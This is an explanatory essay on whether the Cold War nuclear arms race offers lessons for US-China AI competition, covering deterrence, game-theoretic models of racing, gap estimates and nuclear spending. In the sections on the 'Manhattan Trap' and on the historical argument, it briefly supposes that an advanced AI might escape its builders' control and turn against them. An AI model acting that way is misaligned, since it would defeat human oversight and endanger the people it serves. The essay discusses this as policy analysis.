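# Whether the Cold War nuclear arms race offers lessons on national self-interest in AI competition

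## The nuclear arms race and the AI race in outline

In the nuclear arms race, which lasted from the late 1940s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons largely in response to each other. The "AI race" is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Politicians, strategists and AI researchers often compare the two, and many do so to ask whether racing serves a country's national interest, meaning its survival, security, prosperity and freedom of action. Some read the Cold War as evidence that racing harms the countries that do it, while others read it as evidence that racing benefits them. A third group thinks AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the history to help.

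### From the first bomb to the Soviet collapse

The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program it began because it feared Germany would build them first. It tested one in July 1945 and in August destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more. For the next four years it was the only nuclear power. The Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the American project, tested its own bomb in August 1949, years before most US intelligence analysts expected it.

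The United States responded with the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can release hundreds of times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists exploded the first such device in November 1952. Soviet scientists tested a bomb powered partly by fusion nine months later and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The two countries then competed over how to deliver these weapons. A missile could travel between them in about half an hour, while a bomber took hours. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. The United States had its own in service by 1959 and began deploying missiles on submarines in 1960.

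In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the standoff that followed is the usual example of how close the two countries came to nuclear war. The United States then had more than 25,000 warheads. The Soviet Union had a little over 3,000, by outside estimates, and spent the rest of the decade catching up. By about 1970 the two had reached parity, or rough equality in the missiles and bombers able to strike the other's homeland, though the total American stockpile was still about twice as large. They signed treaties limiting long-range forces from 1972, and signed the first treaty to cut those forces in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

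The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 in 1986, though some estimates of the Soviet peak run to 45,000. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, the American total was falling while the Soviet total rose, which is not what we would expect if the two countries were matching each other warhead for warhead. The American total fell partly because the United States was retiring short-range weapons, even as it fitted several warheads to each of its long-range missiles.

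### Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that its losses from retaliation would outweigh any gains. Nuclear deterrence depends less on how many weapons a country owns than on how many would survive a surprise attack.

Suppose country A keeps 100 missiles in silos, and country B knows where they are. B fires two missiles at each silo, and each has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. The chance that a silo survives both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so A can expect to have one missile left. In a crisis B has reason to strike first, and A, knowing this, has reason to fire before it loses its missiles. If A also has 32 missiles on submarines that B cannot find, the same attack leaves A with about 33, enough to wreck B's largest cities. B could build 100 more missiles and fire three at each silo, but the expected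 number of survivors would only fall from about 33 to 32.

The submarines have given A a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker. When both sides have one, neither can win a nuclear war, even by firing first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability or, more popularly, mutual assured destruction. Extra warheads then add little safety. However, some technologies, such as a missile shield or a way of tracking submarines, could take away the rival's second strike. A country may want them only for protection, but its rival sees preparation for an attack and responds. Strategists call this a security dilemma.

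AI worries people who think about nuclear strategy because it could free one state from mutual vulnerability while leaving its rivals exposed. Some advocates of racing expect AI to bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all its rivals, including the nuclear-armed ones.

### The AI race in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American companies, lead the AI race. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Recent estimates are close to that average. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Late that month, Tom's Hardware's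 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also gave nine months as the upper end.

Other measurements make the gap look much smaller. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But percentages depend heavily on the scale. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between pairs of answers, and where models released many months apart can differ by only a few percent. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 points in late November and the best Chinese one 47, more than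 a quarter lower.

Estimates of the gap also depend on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Government testers also differ. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and saw the gap widening. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked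 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Six to nine months is a fair estimate for the end of 2026, though it may be low because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release.

Chinese companies stay this close with far less computing power. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. The think tank IFP compares the top laboratories instead of the two countries and puts the ratio at about sixteen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses that ratio to estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and other ways of following the leader. American export controls on chips account for much of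 the shortage, and Washington tightened them again in November. China's strength is in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States.

Private investors pay for most American AI development. By Stanford's count, they invested $285.9 billion in 2025, more than twenty times the $12.4 billion in disclosed Chinese private investment that Wilkins reports in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*. Stanford cautions that the Chinese figure probably understates spending there, because much of the money comes through state-backed funds. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were invented, owned and monopolized by governments, as the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison points out. In AI, he notes in *The National Insecurity of AI*, private companies now decide which models to train and which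 risks to accept. American firms can therefore have their own reasons to race, whether or not racing serves the national interest.

The two governments describe the competition differently. The bluntest American call to race came from the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's twelve members approved the report unanimously. Their first of 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match or surpass people across all cognitive domains. They asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and for the "DX" rating, which gives a defense project top priority for supplies.

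The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 begins by asserting that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance". The administration chose the space race, which "we won", as its precedent. Commenting on the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between publicly seeking dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September 2026, telling an audience in Washington that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

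Official Chinese statements put more weight on development and control. The State Council's 2017 strategy set the goal of a "world-leading" AI industry by 2030 but did not suggest that only one country could reach it. In the summer of 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should be "always under human control". When he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Harsher language comes from outside the government. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes a speech by Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, who said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". An American planner could take that promise as a reason to hurry. Speeches are not enough to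 establish whether China is racing in the American sense.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and they have a dialogue in which they can compare how they test advanced models before release. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear. In Shenzhen, hours before he met Xi, Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). His officials call AI in general "super intelligence", but most writers on the race reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive work, which does not yet exist publicly.

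### Warning, model or false comparison

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to pick different periods of nuclear history, and much of their argument depends on which period they pick.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman treat the nuclear arms race after 1949 as a warning. In AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), they grant that the bomb brought the United States unparalleled influence but argue that the race it started brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. They expect a race to superintelligence to go the same way. If American superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, perhaps by disabling China's nuclear deterrent through cyberattacks, Chinese leaders would have to choose between permanent subordination and attacking American data centers while they still could. The winner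 might also lose control of the system, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled it. They call this combination of dangers the "Manhattan Trap". Their argument shares its main premise with the case for racing, since rivals would have cause to strike only if superintelligence were expected to bring a decisive advantage. If AI brings no such advantage, both the risk of a preventive attack and the benefit of winning shrink. The historian Niall Ferguson is also alarmed, but he draws a more hopeful lesson from the same decades. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), he credits strategic doctrine and arms control with stabilizing the Cold War and finds neither in place for AI.

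By contrast, the commission's members treat the Manhattan Project as a model for winning. So does Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". This comparison includes the crash program, the working bomb and the American monopoly, but leaves out the Soviet test that ended it in 1949. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn instead on the end of the Cold War, suggesting that a lead in powerful AI could give the United States and its allies an "eternal 1991".

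Rebecca Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she contrasts a president who can order a nuclear launch with a company head who decides to release a model. A launch kills directly within half an hour, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when people choose to misuse it. Even so, she finds the comparison useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous responsibility to single individuals. Allison similarly tells policymakers to consult nuclear history, but says the differences matter more than the similarities.

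*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. The scholars surveyed tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy. Hatz thinks the history can still be useful, because even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can teach something if one can identify which difference between the two technologies would make it fail.

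## What it means for an arms race to serve the national interest

An arms race serves a country's national interest only if racing leaves the country better off than its best alternative would have, judged by what its leaders could have known when they chose. A country can finish ahead of its rival, or stronger than it was at the start, and still do worse than if it had held back. People who ask whether racing served the national interest in the Cold War often use different comparisons.

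### Better off than what?

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, he reasoned, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the railways would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a lot of money to be no safer than before. Nicholson favored building. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which by his own reasoning would have left Britain as safe as if both had built, without the expense.

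Russia might have refused such a deal, or agreed and then built anyway. An alternative counts only if the state could carry it out and the rival would probably respond as the alternative requires. But a state usually has more alternatives than disarming or building as fast as it can. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compare three ways to slow a race: acting alone, bargaining tacitly by responding to the rival's actions, and negotiating.

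Even a very dangerous race can serve the national interest if the alternatives are worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider equally disastrous. Racing halves the risk, so leaders who care above all about their country's survival will race. If they could get an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, racing would no longer serve the national interest, even though it would be no more dangerous than before.

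A country can finish ahead in an arms race without serving its national interest, as the Soviet army in Europe shows. Soviet leaders needed a large army to keep control of Eastern Europe, but they deployed more troops than that required and organized them to attack. This gave them an advantage on the ground, but according to Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, it also made them less safe. He sees no reason to think they seriously considered an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950, but Western leaders had to assume the worst. The United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more ways of using them if war broke out in Europe. Jervis concludes that the Soviet Union would have served its interests better by adopting earlier the defensive posture that its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came to favor.

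A state's safety depends on more than its share of power. The political scientist Charles Glaser, writing in GW Research (2012), notes that distance, water and nuclear weapons can all protect a country from a much richer and stronger rival. A lead in weapons does not guarantee safety either. In October 1962 the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet it was far more exposed to destruction than in 1945, when it had only a handful. That does not prove that racing was a mistake, since the Soviet Union might have armed anyway. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly argues that the case for an AI race requires the United States to end up better off than it would under some other strategy, which beating China would not by itself show.

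To serve the national interest, an arms race must also benefit the country as a whole. The Soviet army kept its offensive posture partly because few civilian leaders knew much about it and because Leonid Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military. That posture suited the generals but was bad for the Soviet Union. AI companies that lobby for a race can likewise benefit at their country's expense.

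Restraint toward a rival can also serve a country's own interests. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that this is in America's interest because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would seriously harm the United States even if it won.

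Finally, the absence of nuclear war and the collapse of the Soviet Union don't show that racing was safe for one side and ruinous for the other. A policy that carries a one in ten chance of nuclear war will still end in peace nine times out of ten. People also tend to draw lessons from the most recent war. In 1914 Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said that the arms race had made war inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 agreed. As History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts, the 1930s then seemed to prove him wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outarm Germany, Italy and Japan.

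### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look like a threat to another, can push two countries into an arms race that neither wants. In his classic 1978 article, Jervis traces the dilemma to the lack of a world government that could enforce promises between states. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, British leaders saw it as a threat. They argued that a stronger German fleet would let the German army invade Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. They were right about the German fleet but often overlooked the danger their own fleet posed to German trade and colonies.

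The dilemma gets worse when leaders fail to notice it. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that the treaty creating NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. Any nation that felt threatened, he said, should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when no one pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive plans. Jervis adds that leaders who think this way see money as the only cost of new weapons, because they overlook how the rival will respond.

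The opposite mistake, treating an aggressor as a state that only wants security, can be worse. British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War. Their policy would have suited such a state, but in Jervis's judgment it helped destroy Europe.

### Three games

Whether a state should race depends heavily on how it and its rival rank the possible outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and country A's number comes first.

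In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

By racing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, B does the same, and both end up with 2 when they could each have had 3 by holding back. It would be against A's interest to hold back alone or to trust a promise that B gains by breaking. An agreement that both sides can enforce would serve them both.

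Repetition can substitute for enforcement. Suppose the two countries play every year, treat the numbers as values rather than ranks, and agree to hold back until one cheats, after which both race forever. A cheat gains one point this year and loses one point in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off if it values each year's points at more than 50 percent of the previous year's. If the other side takes an extra year to notice, the cheat gains the extra point twice, and the threshold rises to about 71 percent. This is one reason verification matters. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, similarly emphasizes reciprocity, the prospect of future dealings and the ability to tell cooperation from cheating.

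However, real weapons accumulate, and a state that got far enough ahead could end the game by force. If AI can give one state a decisive advantage, there may be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

In a trust dilemma, each side's best outcome is shared restraint.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The usual illustration comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and a hunter who expects the others to leave should go too. Likewise, A should hold back only if it is confident enough that B will. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half.

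A's best policy is to raise that confidence on both sides. Jervis recommends inspection, and splitting a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. A can even gain by making B safer. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles from attack, because a less vulnerable rival would have less to fear from cooperating.

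The trust A needs also depends on how much it would lose if B cheated. If A's payoff for holding back alone falls from 1 to −5, A needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back too. Americans disagreed about the size of that loss when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

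Katzke and Futerman consider a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because it could ruin even the winner. In their illustration, shared restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But 0 is far too high for a government that expects the winner to end its independence. Such a government would need much more assurance that its rival will hold back.

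In deadlock, each side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. But in a deadlock both countries also prefer racing to an agreement to stop, so the race serves them both. Diplomats who mistake a deadlock for a prisoner's dilemma will waste years on a treaty that neither government wants, and those who make the reverse mistake will pass up a treaty that would have helped both countries.

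A country might prefer that both sides race, rather than both hold back, because it has other enemies or because the technology is useful whatever its rival does. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and factories, for example, has a reason to build it even if no other country does. One government with this preference is enough to rule out mutual restraint. Stalin's government may have had it. Jervis doubts that any reasonable American offer could have persuaded Stalin to forgo nuclear weapons, since the Americans would still have known how to build them.

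In another game, called Chicken, even being left behind is better for each side than both racing. Each side would give way if it were sure the other would race, so each has a reason to appear committed to racing.

### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

Jervis returned to the question of whether the Cold War was a security dilemma in 2001, when historians had begun to work through the Soviet archives. If it was, he reasoned, the records should show two frightened governments that would have settled for what they had but did not, mainly because each feared the other would exploit its restraint.

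Jervis concluded that the Cold War as a whole was not a security dilemma. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was. Soviet leaders would not, because they believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along. The Americans thought the Soviet Union was bound to expand, so they tried to reduce its influence wherever they could. In Jervis's view, better diplomacy could have brought periods of calm but could not have ended the conflict. His conclusion surprised admirers of his earlier work. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Gavin recalls asking him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not. Jervis acknowledged in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers over the years.

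He was more open to seeing the nuclear competition as a security dilemma, at least after the Soviet Union acquired a second-strike capability in the mid-1960s. From then on, he found, leaders on both sides feared falling behind more than they hoped to gain from being ahead, and more empathy and ingenuity could have moved them toward a common interest. If he is right, two governments with incompatible aims can still gain by limiting their weapons, and a limit on AI could serve both American and Chinese leaders even while their wider quarrels continue. It also follows that racing could have been the right choice for a superpower in 1950 and the wrong one in 1970.

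### Rational and suboptimal arming

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, sorts arms races by whether a buildup is a state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If it is, arming is rational, even if it provokes a war, because the state would have been worse off staying out of the race. The danger in that case comes from the state's situation. If a buildup is not the best option, arming is suboptimal, and the race itself makes the state less safe.

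Glaser applied this to the German naval and army buildups before the First World War, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. According to Thomas Pankratz's review for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, he found that nearly all the states had harmed their own security by arming. Pankratz thought the reasoning sound but doubted that the cases could guide policy, partly because they involved great powers of similar standing, which no longer existed in 2004. That objection is weaker now that the United States has a close rival in AI. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) used Glaser's idea to urge skepticism about new technology races, but granted that some rapid efforts to develop new weapons are justified.

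The usual explanations for why a state would arm against its own interest are domestic. Armed services want money, independence and prestige, and they can get them by convincing the public that threats are large, even if no general wants a war. Politicians can also make it harder for themselves to change course. By one account that Jervis describes, President Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to win public support for opposing a former ally, and after that, leaders knew they would suffer politically if they tried to reduce tensions.

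The political scientist Brendan Green reviewed about 20,000 pages of American documents for a book on the nuclear competition of 1969 to 1979 and found little evidence that the military had blocked arms control (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable XXIII-11*). In his account, civilian leaders competed because they thought mutual vulnerability was fragile and an advantage was worth having. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

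Glaser replied that Green had underestimated the military's influence. He also thought Green had not explained why civilians so consistently supported weapons aimed at Soviet nuclear forces. Green seems to have the better documentary evidence on who made the decisions. But civilians can choose badly too, so his evidence does not settle whether the buildup was in the American interest.

### The argument from history

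The argument that the Cold War shows racing for AI to be a mistake has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Racing left each superpower worse off than the restraint available to it would have.
2. That restraint could be made safe, so that neither side would have been at the other's mercy if the other cheated.
3. The AI race shares the features of the nuclear race that made premises 1 and 2 true.
4. Racing for AI is therefore against the interest of the countries that do it.

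To refute premise 1, a critic would have to show that racing gave a superpower something restraint could not have, and that this was worth the expense and the risk of war. Green's claim that nuclear competition can strengthen deterrence and strain a rival's resources would refute the premise if the gains proved large enough. Soviet records would also refute it if they showed that the leadership would have exploited American restraint or refused every workable limit. The premise could also be true of only one superpower, since a race that exhausted the Soviet Union might have been worth it for the United States.

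Premise 2 would fail if either side could have cheated on a workable agreement for long enough to gain a dangerous advantage before the other could respond. Patell and Guest point out that a government's intentions can also change when new leaders take over or when it becomes much more powerful. This problem is harder because inspectors can count missiles but cannot check what a future president will want. A convincing case that restraint would have been safe therefore has to show that each side could have protected itself even if the other's intentions changed.

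Premise 3 is the most open to challenge, because the case for nuclear restraint relied heavily on mutual vulnerability, which made extra warheads nearly worthless and modest cheating survivable. Evidence that AI could bring a decisive advantage would undermine the premise. So would evidence that most of AI's benefits are economic and come to a country whatever its rival does, since the two governments might then be in deadlock. The premise would also be weaker if inspectors could not tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this is doubtful when private companies are building the most capable models and selling them to the public.

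Refuting premise 3 would not show that racing for AI serves the national interest. Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons count against racing. For example, an advanced AI system might act on its own and turn against the country that built it, which a warhead cannot do. People who treat the Manhattan Project as a model also have to show that AI resembles the bomb in whatever made the bomb worth building first, but that the winner's monopoly would last longer than the four years the US nuclear monopoly did, or would matter more while it lasted.

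## What the arms race cost and whether the spending paid

Between 1940 and 1996 the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons, in 1996 dollars. Nobody knows how much the Soviet Union spent on nuclear weapons, but its military as a whole probably took about twice as large a share of the economy as the American military did. Each country would have wanted some nuclear weapons even without a race. Whether the race was worth the money therefore depends on how much each country spent beyond what those weapons would have cost, and what it got for the extra spending.

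### The American bill

The American total comes from *Atomic Audit*, a study that Stephen Schwartz directed at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The government had never tried to track the full cost, as Schwartz explained in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (1998), so his team spent four years estimating it from incomplete records and a newly declassified Pentagon database. They included the cost of the weapons, the missiles and aircraft that carried them, the systems for controlling them, the defenses against a Soviet attack, and the cleanup.

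The hardest costs to assign were those of forces that could fight with or without nuclear weapons, such as fighter squadrons, artillery and warships. The team charged 15 percent of the cost of these forces to the nuclear program, which came to $1.2 trillion. Schwartz called this share the biggest unknown in the study. A share of 20 percent would have added $400 billion, and he suspected that the real share in the 1950s and 1960s was closer to half. A skeptic could exclude these forces entirely, arguing that the country would have bought most of the ships and planes anyway, and the total would still be about $4.3 trillion.

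By 1996 the government also faced large future bills for radioactive waste and dismantling weapons. These bring the total to $5.8 trillion, according to Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998).

| Purpose | Trillions of 1996 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, bombers, submarines and other means of delivery | 3.2 | 56% |
| Defense against nuclear attack | 0.94 | 16% |
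| Command, communications and intelligence | 0.83 | 14% |
| Bombs and warheads | 0.41 | 7% |
| Cleanup, dismantlement and other costs | about 0.4 | 7% |

Even excluding future costs, nuclear weapons accounted for 29 percent of American military spending over the period and almost 11 percent of all federal spending. Only conventional defense and Social Security cost more.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, developed and built warheads out of its own budget, so the armed services did not have to pay for them. Schwartz points out that officers therefore had little reason to ask for conventional weapons where nuclear ones would do, or to keep their requests modest. In 1956 and 1957 the Army's head of research told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 warheads, more than twice the roughly 70,000 that the United States built during the whole Cold War.

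### How much was excess

Several senior officials estimated how many nuclear weapons the country needed. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, estimated that 720 warheads on 45 submarines would deter the Soviet Union, allowing for some that failed or were destroyed in a Soviet attack. The United States already had about six times as many warheads. General Maxwell Taylor, a former head of the Army, wrote in 1960 that a few hundred reliable missiles and a small number of bombers would be enough. In 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff calculated that weapons equivalent to 400 megatons would destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society, at a time when the arsenal held about 17,000 megatons.

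None of them estimated the cost of the smaller force, but *Atomic Audit* provides figures for a rough calculation. Burke's submarine force would have needed no battlefield weapons and little or no defense against Soviet bombers and missiles. Subtracting the $1.2 trillion spent on dual-purpose forces and the $937 billion spent on defenses saves about $2.1 trillion, or nearly 40 percent of U.S. nuclear spending through 1996. The excess was probably larger, since Burke's force also had no long-range bombers or land-based missiles.

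However, Burke was promoting his own service's submarines. Taylor wanted more money for conventional forces, so following his advice would have meant spending much of the savings on troops. A few hundred warheads might have protected American cities without reassuring Western Europe.

Schwartz would not put a single figure on the waste, because nobody had decided how much deterrence was enough. He concluded that at least hundreds of billions of dollars had gone to programs that added little or nothing to deterrence, drew resources from better ones, or created long-term costs greater than their benefits. The government spent more than $7 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It made so much highly enriched uranium that it stopped production in 1964 and still had a surplus in 1998. Mistakes also added to the demand for weapons. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked for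 forces that could destroy 70 percent of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover. His planners read this as 70 percent of every factory, which created an apparent need for perhaps several thousand more warheads. They did not notice the error for years.

### Contamination and illness

At Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, wartime scientists stored highly radioactive liquid in tanks of carbon steel because stainless steel was scarce. To stop the acid from dissolving the tanks, they added lye and water, which greatly increased the volume of waste. They meant the tanks to be temporary, but after the war nobody returned to the problem, and millions of gallons leaked into the ground. Officials insisted for years that the waste would take centuries to reach the groundwater, but it got there within decades.

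Schwartz's team expected the remaining cleanup to cost $320 billion in 1996 dollars, or a little over $500 billion in 2019 dollars. The Department of Energy has reported a remaining environmental liability above $500 billion every year since 2019, so the expected cost had hardly fallen after more than two decades of work.

About 600,000 people worked in American nuclear weapons plants, and some received needlessly high doses of radiation. Officials at one or more plants entered false readings in the radiation records. When workers fell ill, the Department of Energy spent millions of dollars on lawyers to avoid paying even one claim, because it feared others would follow. Officials also knew that uranium miners, many of them Navajo, were working in dangerous unventilated mines, but wanted to keep production high and uranium cheap. Congress later set up a program to compensate people harmed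 by uranium mining and nuclear testing. By September 2008 the program had paid $1.3 billion on 20,100 claims.

The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests up to 1992, 215 of them in the atmosphere. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer among Americans. In the Soviet Union, a waste tank exploded in 1957 at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people from the contaminated land.

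Some of this harm can't be blamed on the arms race. Fans and respirators would have protected the miners without reducing the number of warheads the country built, and even a small arsenal would have left some waste. But the hurry to build more weapons was the main reason officials gave safety so little attention, and a smaller program would have produced less plutonium and needed fewer tests.

### The Soviet burden

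The Soviet Union published a defense budget every year, but by the 1960s the figures were far too low. Throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, the published budget stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles. In 1980 that amounted to 2.8 percent of national output as Western economists measure it. The economic historian Mark Harrison calls this "a transparent lie". In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003), he says the motive was to influence arms negotiations, in which Soviet diplomats kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets.

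American analysts had trouble working out how much the Soviet Union really spent on its military. They could count missiles and tanks, but then had to estimate what these cost an economy where officials set prices by decree and conscription kept soldiers' pay low. Such estimates are hard even with good records. According to *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018), a RAND Corporation team with access to the US Air Force's official budget figures could once account for only about half of the money.

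Estimates of the Soviet defense burden also depend on which prices are used. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* puts Soviet defense spending at about 8 percent of output in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. The dollar figure is higher partly because American analysts valued each Soviet conscript at an American soldier's pay, which made a large conscript army look expensive.

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, from about 6.5 percent of output to between 11 and 13 percent. It had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more than it had assumed, not that there were twice as many of them, so the higher figure was a sign of inefficiency as much as of military strength. One critic argued, in a memorandum that the CIA later released, that even the new estimate was too low and that the agency's own data implied about 20 percent for 1980. In a secret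 assessment from the mid-1980s, the CIA put the share at about 14 percent, compared with 7 percent in the United States, and found that the Soviet share had hardly changed since 1965.

By 1989 even Soviet leaders were giving different figures for the military's share of the economy. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, still said 3 percent in March, but Gorbachev admitted to 9 percent in May. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency stood by 15 to 17 percent, according to *The Embattled Soviet Economy* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Foyen's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* describes a study that independent researchers did for a Stockholm peace institute. They put real spending at five to seven times the official figure of barely 2 percent, which implies 10 to 14 percent.

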